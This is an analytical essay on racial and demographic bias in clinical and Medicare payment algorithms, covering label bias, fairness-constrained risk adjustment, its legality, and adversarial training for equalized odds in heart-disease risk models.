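Care-management programs give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are limited, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes, so a patient whom the selection software ranks too high takes someone else's place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial version of this software. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

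The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but not race, to predict total medical costs for the current year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

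At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anemia. These are physical measurements, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses do not fully explain the gap.

Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The score was therefore close to calibrated for cost within each group, but at a given score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. This was because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less when the researchers matched the specific illnesses. Less of their spending went to inpatient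 surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

All of these patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad causes: poverty, which makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time away from work and children, and discrimination or mistrust, which can affect how doctors and patients interact. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

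To estimate how many Black patients the program was missing, the researchers simulated replacing a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it. They repeated this until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably raise the share less, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance.

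In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label (the outcome a model learns to predict). They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
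| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became better at finding ill patients, which the program needed, but worse at finding expensive ones. Doctors' judgment had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and the figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

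The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the fix required only a better label, not a new statistical technique for removing race from the predictions. Their measure is limited because it counts mild and severe illnesses equally, and because the sickest patients do not always benefit most from extra help.

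*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for comparing possible labels that may help model builders spot a bad one before a model is put into use. In its developers' test on the same three labels, 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased one, though this helps only if a better label is available.

### Medicare's formula and racial gaps in spending

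Medicare's payment formula has to produce a dollar amount, not just rank patients by illness as a hospital can. The formula reflects spending in traditional Medicare, so any shortfall in the care of minority patients there affects what private Medicare Advantage plans receive. According to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025), Medicare Advantage accounts for more than $450 billion a year and enrolls a disproportionate share of minority beneficiaries.

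In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Marissa Reitsma, Thomas McGuire and Sherri Rose (2025) kept spending as the label but changed the average payment that the formula must produce for each group. They started with a random 20% sample of people in traditional Medicare and kept the 4,398,035 who were 65 or older and did not also have Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. The baseline formula predicted each person's 2019 spending from 2018 data on age, sex, 86 condition categories, six combinations of conditions, and whether the person had first joined Medicare because of a disability. It had no input for race and resembled the government's formula, except that it also had an input for each county.

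| Group | People | Mean observed spending | Net compensation | Mean number of conditions | Died in the payment year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,785,544 | $8,557 | −$129 | 1.4 | 4.0% |
| Black | 244,408 | $7,734 | $691 | 1.4 | 3.5% |
| Hispanic | 151,163 | $6,550 | $1,088 | 1.1 | 2.8% |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | 82,367 | $5,868 | $1,513 | 0.9 | 2.3% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 16,332 | $9,043 | −$448 | 1.5 | 3.8% |

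The formula's average prediction, which is observed spending plus net compensation, was $8,425 for Black beneficiaries and $8,428 for White beneficiaries, but observed spending was $823 lower for Black beneficiaries. An insurer that enrolled people like these and spent what traditional Medicare spends on them would make money on the average Black, Hispanic or Asian member and lose money on the average White or American Indian member.

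The commercial care-management software did not overpredict Black patients' costs in this way. One likely reason is that its inputs included past costs and procedures, which can indicate that a particular patient used little care. Medicare's formula relies on diagnoses, so it predicts what people with those diagnoses typically cost.

Making the payment formula more accurate could therefore make it less fair. If analysts added race as an input, ordinary regression would bring every group's net compensation to zero. Payments would fall by $691 for each Black member and $1,513 for each Asian member, and rise by $129 for each White member. They would then match each group's historical spending, including any differences caused by poor access to care.

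### Setting targets above current spending

Reitsma and colleagues define a "fair spending target" as a level of net compensation chosen in advance for a group. They tested two sets of targets above zero, the level that ordinary regression with race as an input would produce.

The first set of targets is based on an estimate of what each group would cost if it had the same access to care as White beneficiaries. The researchers fitted a separate regression to White beneficiaries only, using age, sex, number of diagnosed conditions, disability history and county. They then applied it to the members of every other group and averaged the predictions for each group. A group's target is the gap between this average and what the group actually cost.

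| Group | Net compensation under the baseline | Extra payment | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $691 | $518 | $1,209 |
| Hispanic | $1,088 | $513 | $1,601 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | $1,513 | $604 | $2,117 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | −$448 | $300 | −$148 |

This explains why a group can receive more than it costs and still qualify for an increase. By this estimate, Black beneficiaries would have cost $8,943 each if they had had the same access to care as White beneficiaries, $1,209 more than they actually cost. The baseline formula already pays $691 of that difference (57%), and the extra $518 covers the rest.

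The second, simpler set of targets adds 5% of average spending, or $417, for every member of the four groups. The researchers took the 5% from the bonus that Medicare pays to highly rated plans, not from an estimate of unmet need.

The estimates behind the first set could be wrong in either direction. People with poor access to doctors have fewer diagnoses on record, so the White regression treats them as healthier than they are. Reitsma and colleagues think this makes their estimates of the disparities too low. But the regression counts conditions without distinguishing between them. If the conditions common among Black beneficiaries are cheaper to treat than average, some of the $518 reflects a different mix of illnesses rather than a difference in access. The method also treats White beneficiaries' spending as the right amount, although some of it may pay for care that does patients little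 good.

The results for particular groups are harder to defend. The largest extra payment per person goes to Asian and Pacific Islander beneficiaries, who have the fewest diagnosed conditions and the lowest death rate of the four groups. The smallest goes to American Indian and Alaska Native beneficiaries, who have the most diagnosed conditions and the highest death rate. Even with the extra $300, an insurer would lose an average of $148 on each of them, so it would still have a reason to avoid them. Spending gaps are a poor measure of health gaps, so a regulator who cared mainly about health would probably rank these groups differently.

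Reitsma and colleagues present both sets as tests of the algorithms and say that actual targets should come from broad consultation and further research. In practice, Congress or CMS would choose the targets. The two sets differ in which group should gain most. Moving from the first to the second would lower the payment for each Asian beneficiary by $187 and raise it for each American Indian beneficiary by $117.

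### Two ways to reach the targets

Constrained regression changes the dollar amounts for the formula's existing inputs, as in the Dutch and MarketScan studies. Here it has five constraints:

minimize Σ(observed − predicted)² subject to

- net compensation = target, for each of the four groups
- total predicted spending = total observed spending

Analysts need to know people's race to fit the formula but not to apply it. An insurer receives the same payment for two people with the same age, sex, county, disability history and diagnoses, whatever their race.

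Post-processing adds $518 to the baseline prediction for every Black beneficiary, $513 for every Hispanic beneficiary, and so on. To keep the total unchanged, it subtracts a uniform amount from the prediction for every White beneficiary.

The published figures make it possible to work out the size of this transfer, which Reitsma and colleagues do not report themselves. Multiplying each group's extra payment by its size gives:

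| Group | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 244,408 × $518 | $126.6 million |
| Hispanic | 151,163 × $513 | $77.5 million |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | 82,367 × $604 | $49.7 million |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 16,332 × $300 | $4.9 million |
| All four groups | | $258.8 million |

Dividing about $259 million among 3,785,544 White beneficiaries gives a deduction of roughly $68 each. This transfer is 0.7% of all spending in the sample. Medicare Advantage has a larger share of minority members, so the same targets would require a larger deduction there. Reitsma and colleagues estimate that meeting the targets with new money would raise Medicare Advantage spending by less than 2%.

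Neither method made the predictions much worse on people outside the data used for fitting.

| Method | Targets | R-squared | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 12.7% | $8,359 |
| Constrained regression | based on disparities | 12.6% | $8,380 |
| Post-processing | based on disparities | 12.7% | $8,367 |
| Constrained regression | 5% of mean spending | 12.7% | $8,374 |
| Post-processing | 5% of mean spending | 12.7% | $8,366 |

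The largest increase in mean absolute error was $21, and R-squared fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. The results were similar for the cohorts a year earlier and a year later.

For post-processing, the change in R-squared can be predicted without running the analysis. Adding an amount d to every prediction in a group raises that group's mean squared error by

d² + 2d × (the group's net compensation)

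For Black beneficiaries, the increase is 518² + 2 × 518 × 691, or about 984,000. Weighted by each group's share of the sample, and including the deduction for White beneficiaries, the increases total about 162,000. The variance of spending is 18,581², or about 345 million, so R-squared should fall by about 0.05 percentage points.

As in the MarketScan study, so small a loss of R-squared does not show that the money went to the right groups.

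### Conditions and counties that gain

The two methods distribute the money differently within each group. Constrained regression alters the dollar amounts that the payment formula assigns to each characteristic. Johnson (2026), in *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, a presentation to MedPAC, calculates the payment for a 74-year-old woman under the current formula. Her age and sex add $4,170, diabetes with chronic complications adds $1,753, and vascular disease with complications adds $4,804, for a total of $10,727. Dividing this by average spending of $10,558 gives her risk score, 1.016. Medicare multiplies a plan's payment by its members' scores.

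Constrained regression changes the payments for conditions, such as the $1,753 for diabetes. With the disparities-based targets, the median change for a condition was −$14, and the middle half of the changes ranged from −$68 to $30. Payments tended to rise for conditions that were more common in the four groups than in the whole sample. The pattern was similar for people whose race Medicare records as "other", although this group had no target.

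These changes are small compared with the 180% increase for schizophrenia in the MarketScan study, so they give insurers less reason to look for particular diagnoses. They also look too small to account for the full $518 for Black beneficiaries, who have 1.4 conditions on average. Some of the money probably comes through the amounts for county and disability history. Fifteen percent of Black beneficiaries first joined Medicare because of a disability, compared with 7% of White beneficiaries. The government's formula has no county inputs, because Medicare accounts for geography separately in its county benchmarks. A constraint on that formula might have to change the condition amounts considerably more.

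The researchers also compared counties by the socioeconomic part of the Social Vulnerability Index, a federal measure of deprivation. Post-processing adds the same amount for every Black beneficiary, in rich and poor counties alike. Constrained regression generally predicted higher spending than post-processing did for people in more deprived counties, in all racial and ethnic groups. White beneficiaries in poor counties would therefore tend to do better under constrained regression, and Black beneficiaries in rich counties worse.

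Reitsma and colleagues see this as an advantage of constrained regression, since poverty and illness tend to occur together. Their argument is good if the aim is to direct money to deprived people generally, but post-processing is a more precise way to compensate for obstacles that Black patients face at every income level, such as the mistrust and discrimination that Obermeyer and colleagues describe.

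Both methods depend on racial data of uncertain quality. The researchers did not have self-reported race and used Medicare's records, which an algorithm had partly filled in. The sample also excludes everyone with Medicaid, so the results do not cover many of the poorest beneficiaries.

### From the plan to the patient

Medicare pays the insurer, not the patient, and the insurer can spend the money on any of its members. In Johnson's hypothetical example, two plans have equally sick members, but one has raised its average risk score from 1.035 to 1.085 by recording more diagnoses. Its monthly rebate, which it can use for supplemental benefits, is $120 per member instead of $88. Everyone in the plan can share those benefits, including members whose scores did not rise.

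A fairness payment would probably spread through a plan in the same way. Using the sample's figures, post-processing would give a plan whose members were half Black and half White about $225 more per member a year. A plan that was 10% Black and 90% White would lose about $9 per member, because the deductions for its White members would outweigh the additions for its Black members. Black patients in the second plan could therefore get slightly poorer benefits, even though the policy is meant to help them.

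Insurers might compete harder for members who bring in more money. They could contract with clinics in Black neighborhoods or arrange transport, but they could also just advertise more. There is some reason to doubt that higher payments would improve access to care, since the current system already pays insurers more than observed spending for Black, Hispanic and Asian beneficiaries, and disparities in access persist in Medicare Advantage. The existing margin may be too small, or insurers may not spend it on removing obstacles to care.

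Reitsma and colleagues did not study how insurers would respond or whether patients' care would improve. They say a reform would need accompanying policies to ensure that the extra money goes toward the causes of disparities. One possibility is to tie part of the payment to results, such as better blood pressure control among Black members.

### The legality of payment by race

Post-processing would make a federal payment depend directly on a person's race, which would be very hard to defend in a US court. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), the Supreme Court held that any racial classification by the federal government must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court rejected race-conscious college admissions and repeated that remedying the effects of discrimination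 in society at large is not a compelling interest. Disparities in Medicare spending have many causes, so the government would struggle to link a particular extra payment to specific past discrimination that it may lawfully remedy.

Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to the distribution of money. In *Vitolo v. Guzman* (2021), a federal appeals court stopped the government from using race to prioritize applicants for pandemic restaurant aid.

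Constrained regression has a better chance of being upheld because the finished formula treats people of different races identically. But under a principle from *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a neutral rule can still be unconstitutional if the government adopted it because of its effect on a racial group. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), an appeals court upheld a race-neutral admissions policy at a selective high school, even though the board had wanted more diversity. A payment formula fitted to a separate dollar target for each racial group would be more vulnerable, since the targets would be evidence of a racial purpose. Medicare has adopted neither method, so courts have not ruled on them.

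A regulator could avoid much of this risk by setting targets for people who live in deprived counties or have low incomes. The mathematics would be the same. Some of the money would still reach minority beneficiaries, though less precisely, and poor White beneficiaries would gain as well.

### Medicare's formula in late 2026

Medicare Advantage's payment formula uses no fairness constraint, and federal policy is not moving toward one. In its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), CMS says it postponed updating the formula to give the market more time to adjust to the current version, which it had only recently finished phasing in. The main change for 2027 is that most diagnoses insurers submit from reviews of old charts, with no link to a particular visit, will no longer count toward payment. CMS also names three principles for future reform: simplicity, competition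 among plans, and payments that accurately reflect health risk. None of them addresses differences between racial groups.

CMS has also retreated from rewarding equity through its quality ratings. The previous administration had approved a bonus for plans that achieve good results among members with social risk factors. In November 2025, CMS proposed canceling the bonus before it took effect (Becker's, *CMS pitches star ratings reform in 2027 Medicare Advantage rule*). The final rule of April 2026 restored an older, more generous bonus system (Parduhn, 2026, *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul*). In November 2026, CMS proposed another overhaul of the ratings, which would lower plans' income by over $100 billion in ten years, according to *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Parduhn, 2026).

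Larger reforms of the formula are under discussion. In November 2025, CMS asked for public comments on changing risk adjustment, in a rule that proposed no change to the formula itself (AHA, 2025). Johnson's list of options for MedPAC includes machine learning, patient survey data, and fitting the formula to the records of Medicare Advantage members instead of people in traditional Medicare, but not a fairness constraint. Using Medicare Advantage records would not remove label bias if minority members of private plans also receive less care than they need.

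Part of the obstacle is disagreement about what counts as an error. Johnson describes the main goal of risk adjustment as paying each plan accurately, so that plans compete on cost and quality and gain no advantage from which members they enroll. By that standard, paying $1,209 more than a group costs is an error to correct. Reitsma and colleagues would create such a difference deliberately because they consider the group's current spending too low.

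## Adversarial training for heart-disease risk

The payment formulas for mental illness and Medicare had to bring a group's average payment to a target. The difference from the target is a single number, so analysts can constrain it in a regression. Equalized odds is harder to express as a constraint when a model predicts a risk rather than a yes or no, because its strict form requires whole distributions of scores to match across groups. Adversarial training methods train a second model to detect any mismatch and the first model to remove it. In a 2019 study at Stanford, Pfohl and colleagues applied this approach to predictions of cardiovascular risk, which could help a doctor decide whether to prescribe a statin.

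### A predictor and an adversary

The first model, the predictor, turns a patient's record X into a predicted risk f(X). The second model, the adversary, receives that risk and the true outcome Y, and estimates how likely the patient is to belong to each group of the protected attribute A. Let L_pred be the predictor's average error and L_adv the adversary's. Training alternates between two steps:

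- With the predictor fixed, adjust the adversary to minimize L_adv.
- With the adversary fixed, adjust the predictor to minimize L_pred − λL_adv.

Because of the minus sign, the predictor can improve its objective either by predicting events better or by changing its scores so that the adversary guesses the group less well. The adversary then adapts to the new scores, and the cycle repeats with each small batch of patients. After training, the hospital needs only the predictor.

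As with a fairness penalty, λ sets the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. At λ = 0, the predictor trains as usual. If λ is too large, the predictor may predict the same risk for every patient, which gives the adversary no information but is useless to a doctor.

### Why the adversary needs the outcome

The Stanford figures for women and men show how the adversary's inputs determine the fairness criterion. Women make up 62% of the patients but about 53% of those who had an event. Suppose the adversary receives only the score, and the predictor is perfect, so it flags everyone who will have an event and nobody else. A flag would still help the adversary predict sex, because it lowers the chance that the patient is a woman from 62% to about 53%. Training would therefore penalize even a perfect predictor. The penalty disappears only when women and men have the same distribution of scores,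 which is demographic parity.

If the adversary also receives the outcome, the perfect predictor's flag adds no information. For a patient who had an event, the outcome alone already gives a 53% chance that the patient is a woman. The score helps the adversary only if it differs between women and men with the same outcome, and removing that difference gives equalized odds.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, prove both results using entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain the group remains given what the adversary knows. The entropy is also the lowest average error any adversary can reach. The score is useless to the best possible adversary in these two cases:

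- Without the outcome: H(A | f(X)) = H(A), which holds only if f(X) is independent of A.
- With the outcome: H(A | f(X), Y) = H(A | Y), which holds only if f(X) is independent of A among patients with the same Y.

The proofs assume that the adversary finds the best possible guess and that training settles down. With neural networks, neither is certain.

An artificial example from the same paper shows how a predictor can keep its score from revealing group membership. The inputs are group membership r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u that averages one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary training produced a score based on 0.7u + 0.7r. Training against an adversary that was not given the outcome produced one based on 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the average group difference in u. A model can thus satisfy a fairness criterion by treating people with the same measurement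 differently according to their group. The Stanford models could do this too, because their inputs included race, sex and age.

### Origins of the method

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) introduced adversarial training as a way to make classifiers fair. The adversary received the predictor's internal representation of each record but not the outcome, so the method targeted demographic parity. In one test, Edwards and Storkey predicted hospital readmission from about 100,000 US records, with race as the protected attribute. They found training hard to stabilize, because an adversary that is too good gives the predictor only a weak signal about how to improve, and one that is too poor gives an uninformative signal.

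Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* that the choice of training examples for the adversary also determines which fairness criterion the method targets. Training the adversary only on people with one outcome targets equal opportunity. In their test on census data, an adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women improved fairness much more than one trained on the natural mix, which was 67% men, but it also reduced accuracy more.

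Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary the model's final score and, for equalized odds, the true outcome. They predicted whether people in the census data earned over $50,000. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5% and nearly equalized the rates at which the model missed high-earning women and men. Women's miss rate stayed at about 45%, while men's rose from 37% to 43%, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. The researchers call the method "touchy" because the wrong settings quickly make training fail.

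Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, designed a separate adversarial objective for each fairness criterion. They observed that an ideal adversary that receives only yes-or-no predictions and outcomes has the same effect as a fairness penalty on the gap between groups. They preferred to give the adversary the model's internal summary of the data, which limits the unfairness of any later model built on that summary. They tested this on insurance claims from over 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the protected attribute. On seven of ten new prediction tasks, their model had the smallest equalized odds gap of the five compared.

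### Four models of cardiovascular risk

Pfohl and colleagues hoped to improve on the Pooled Cohort Equations, the US formula that estimates a person's ten-year cardiovascular risk from nine measurements. Earlier studies had found that it overestimated risk for women and for Chinese patients, and underestimated it for Korean women. The Stanford data covered 250,509 patients aged 40 or over with no diagnosis of cardiovascular disease and no recent prescription for a cholesterol-lowering drug. Of these, 3,388 later had a cardiovascular event. The model's inputs left out test results, so they showed that a doctor had measured a patient's cholesterol but not whether it was high.

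The researchers trained an ordinary model and three adversarial ones, one each for race (six groups), sex, and age (four bands). They gave the adversary both the model's score and the outcome in order to target equalized odds. Each adversarial model addressed only one attribute, so a hospital that adopted the race model would have no assurance of fairness by sex or age.

| | Ordinary | Race | Sex | Age |
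|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.773 | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.694 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| Brier score | 0.0143 | 0.0137 | 0.0138 | 0.0136 |

The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold drops to catch more of the events. For a model that guesses at random, it equals the event rate, which is about 0.014 here.

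The researchers used the earth mover's distance to measure how closely the scores matched across groups. This is the average amount by which one group's scores would have to shift to match another's. Among patients without an event, adversarial training reduced the mean distance between groups by 88% for race, 91% for sex and 94% for age. Among patients with an event, who are the people statins are meant to help, the reductions were smaller, at 65%, 82% and 48%. One likely reason is that these patients made up only 1.35% of the adversary's examples.

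The loss of AUROC depended partly on how the researchers chose their final models. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each model. For the adversarial models, they kept the combination that matched the groups' scores most closely, provided its AUROC on the validation data was above 0.7. Under this rule, a slightly closer match could outweigh a large loss of AUROC. With a different rule, they might have chosen models that were nearly as well matched and ranked patients better, so the table does not show how small the loss of AUROC could be under equalized odds.

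### Results by group

The adversarial columns below refer to the model trained for the attribute in question.

| Group | Event rate | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, adversarial | Precision-recall area, ordinary | Precision-recall area, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.4% | 0.726 | 0.704 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Black | 2.7% | 0.785 | 0.740 | 0.244 | 0.158 |
| Hispanic | 1.5% | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.081 | 0.113 |
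| Other race | 1.3% | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| Unknown race | 0.5% | 0.824 | 0.770 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| White | 1.4% | 0.768 | 0.744 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| Women | 1.2% | 0.768 | 0.749 | 0.084 | 0.100 |
| Men | 1.7% | 0.769 | 0.731 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Age 40–55 | 0.6% | 0.726 | 0.689 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Age 55–65 | 1.3% | 0.741 | 0.742 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Age 65–75 | 2.0% | 0.699 | 0.672 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
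| Age 75 and over | 4.0% | 0.679 | 0.662 | 0.135 | 0.153 |

The AUROC was lower under the adversarial model than under the ordinary one in nine of the twelve groups. The gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUROC narrowed only from 0.103 to 0.088, whereas exact equalized odds would have closed it. Hispanic patients, who had the lowest AUROC under the ordinary model, gained slightly, from 0.721 to 0.724. Asian patients fell from 0.726 to 0.704, the lowest AUROC of any racial group under either model.

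Black patients had the highest event rate of any racial group, so they had the most to gain from a good score. AUROC for this group fell from 0.785 to 0.740, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.244 to 0.158. Chance could account for much of the change, because the test set was a tenth of the data and contained roughly 900 Black patients and 24 events among them. The researchers give no confidence intervals.

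The age model lost the most overall AUROC, 0.079, but its average loss within the four age bands was only about 0.02. Ranking older patients above younger ones raises the overall AUROC, and adversarial training for age removes much of that ranking. Most of the loss therefore came from comparisons between age bands. Those comparisons matter to a doctor deciding which patients need a statin, because patients aged 75 and over had events more than six times as often as those aged 40 to 55.

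Equalized odds also changes the meaning of a score. In any group, the odds of an event among patients with score s are

(share of the ill with score s / share of the healthy with score s) × (event rate / (1 − event rate))

Equalized odds requires patients with the same outcome to have the same distribution of scores in every group, but it does not change how common events are in each group. If a model satisfied it exactly, the odds of an event at any given score would be about seven times as high for patients aged 75 and over as for those aged 40 to 55, and about twice as high for Black patients as for White patients. Doctors who used one threshold for everyone would then withhold statins from some Black and older patients while prescribing them to White and younger patients at lower risk. The Stanford models met the criterion only approximately, so the actual differences would be smaller.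 Pfohl and colleagues did not estimate how the models would affect treatment or health. Later studies of statin prescribing address that question.

### Error rates at the 7.5% threshold

The researchers also compared the groups' error rates at the 7.5% threshold from the statin guidelines. They report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of those rates divided by their mean.

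| Attribute | False negatives, ordinary | False negatives, adversarial | False positives, ordinary | False positives, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.267 | 0.044 | 0.451 | 0.563 |
| Sex | 0.118 | 0.007 | 0.477 | 0.231 |
| Age | 0.347 | 0.043 | 0.927 | 0.522 |

For sex and age, adversarial training greatly reduced the variation in both false negative and false positive rates, the two components of equalized odds. For race, at this threshold, the variation in false negative rates fell by more than 80%, but the variation in false positive rates rose by a quarter. Pfohl and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training greatly reduced both kinds of variation therefore does not hold for race.

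The coefficient of variation also does not show how high the error rates are, and the paper does not report them. Suppose a model misses 50% of events in one group and 80% in another, with false positive rates of 4% and 2%. The coefficients are 0.23 for false negatives and 0.33 for false positives. Now suppose all the scores shrink until the model flags hardly anyone, so that it misses 95% and 98% of events and has false positive rates of 0.4% and 0.1%. The coefficient for false negatives falls to 0.02 and the one for false positives rises to 0.6. A model that is nearly useless in both groups can therefore produce the same pattern as the race model.

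Something like this may have happened at Stanford. The test set had only about 340 events, including roughly 24 among Black patients and 16 among patients of unknown race. With so few events, the six miss rates would differ by chance even if the true rates were identical. If the model missed half of the events in every group, chance alone would typically produce a coefficient of about 0.17. A value as low as 0.044 is typical only if the model misses well over 90% of events. This estimate is rough, but it suggests the race model flagged very few of the patients who went on to have an event.

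The threshold makes this plausible. The guidelines' 7.5% is a ten-year risk, but the Stanford patients were followed for an average of 2.9 years. If risk is constant over time, 7.5% over ten years corresponds to about 2.2% over 2.9 years. A patient with a 7.5% risk over 2.9 years has a ten-year risk of about 24%, roughly three times the level at which the guidelines recommend considering a statin. Even among patients aged 75 and over, the average risk during follow-up was only 4%. The reported error rates are therefore weak evidence about real statin decisions. A threshold near 2.2% would have been a better test, and the adversarial models might have done better at that threshold because they brought the whole distributions of scores closer together.

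### What the Brier scores show

Equalized odds generally conflicts with calibration within groups, yet all three adversarial models had lower Brier scores than the ordinary model. Pfohl and colleagues interpret this as better calibration and say they observed no trade-off. A lower Brier score doesn't establish either claim, because the score reflects both calibration and how well a model separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

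Giving every patient the average event rate p yields a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.0133 for the Stanford patients. All four models scored worse, the best at 0.0136. Within each sex and each of the four age bands, giving every patient the group's own event rate would also have scored better than either the ordinary or the adversarial model. The comparison is approximate because it uses the event rates of all patients, and those in the test set may have differed slightly. But it shows that a model can lower its Brier score by moving its predictions toward the average, which makes them less informative. The lower AUROCs are consistent with that explanation.

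In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) lists several common mistakes, including the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration. He also warns against dismissing a model because its score is close to p(1 − p). When events are rare and hard to predict, even perfect knowledge of each patient's risk may barely improve on that value. The Stanford models ranked patients much better than chance, so they were not useless.

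For rare events, the Brier score is also insensitive to large errors in calibration. Adding an error of ε to every correct prediction raises the expected score by ε². If a model overestimated every Stanford patient's risk by two percentage points, its average prediction would be about two and a half times too high, but its Brier score would rise by only 0.0004. The adversarial models' scores differed from the ordinary model's by 0.0005 to 0.0007. To tell whether calibration improved, the researchers would have had to compare predicted and observed risks within each group.

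### Patients of unknown race

The data partly explain the race model's uneven results. The hospital had no recorded race for 30,300 patients, and the researchers treated them as a separate group. Only 0.5% of these patients had a recorded event, well under half the rate of any other racial group. The ordinary model gave them clearly lower scores than the other five groups, whose score distributions mostly overlapped.

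An adversary could therefore reduce its error most easily by distinguishing patients of unknown race from the rest. In response, the predictor moved these patients' scores into the range of the other five groups, which disrupted the existing similarity among those five groups' scores. Pfohl and colleagues describe this as the main effect of adversarial training for race. Most of the adjustment addressed missing records, and it may have increased differences between groups that people actually belong to.

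Group sizes probably made this worse. The adversary's error is an average over patients, and Black patients made up only 3.6% of the data, so learning to recognize them could reduce that error only slightly. Patients of unknown race outnumbered them by more than three to one and so counted for more in the average. The census experiments of Beutel and colleagues suggest giving each group equal weight in the adversary's training. Researchers could also leave patients of unknown race out of the adversary's data while still predicting their risk.

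It is unclear why these patients had so few events. Their follow-up was slightly longer than average, so they did not leave the hospital's records sooner. Some may have received most of their care elsewhere, which would leave gaps in both their demographic data and their diagnoses. In that case, their low scores partly reflected missing outcomes, and raising the scores may have accidentally corrected a real error.

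### Adversarial training on health records in 2025 and 2026

In *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022) found two other early medical studies that had tried to reduce racial bias during training, through adversarial training or a fairness penalty. In both studies, this failed to reduce bias, and other methods worked better.

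Adversarial training has since become a common baseline for new methods. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) compares its method with an adversary that takes a summary of each patient's record as input. *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* (2025) uses an adversary whose only input is the predicted outcome. Such an adversary targets demographic parity, so it is a weak baseline for methods that aim to equalize error rates.

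Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, used Florida hospital records to predict which patients with heart failure would die or return to the hospital within six months. They chose equal opportunity as their criterion because a missed patient may not get closer monitoring or follow-up. Among 4,790 patients whose hearts pumped too weakly, the original model missed Hispanic patients 1.22 times as often as White patients. Adversarial training brought the ratio to 0.99. The ratio alone does not show whether the model found more Hispanic patients or missed more White ones. In the census experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the main change was that the model missed more men. The heart-failure models also ranked patients poorly, with AUROCs of about 0.64 for this type of heart failure, so nearly equal miss rates would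 still leave many patients in both groups without extra care.

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) studies how balancing the numbers of patients from different demographic groups in the training data affects predictions of death in intensive care. Whether balancing appeared to improve fairness depended on the measure and on how finely the researchers divided the patients. The Stanford race model's results also depended on the measure, and were opposite for false negatives and false positives.

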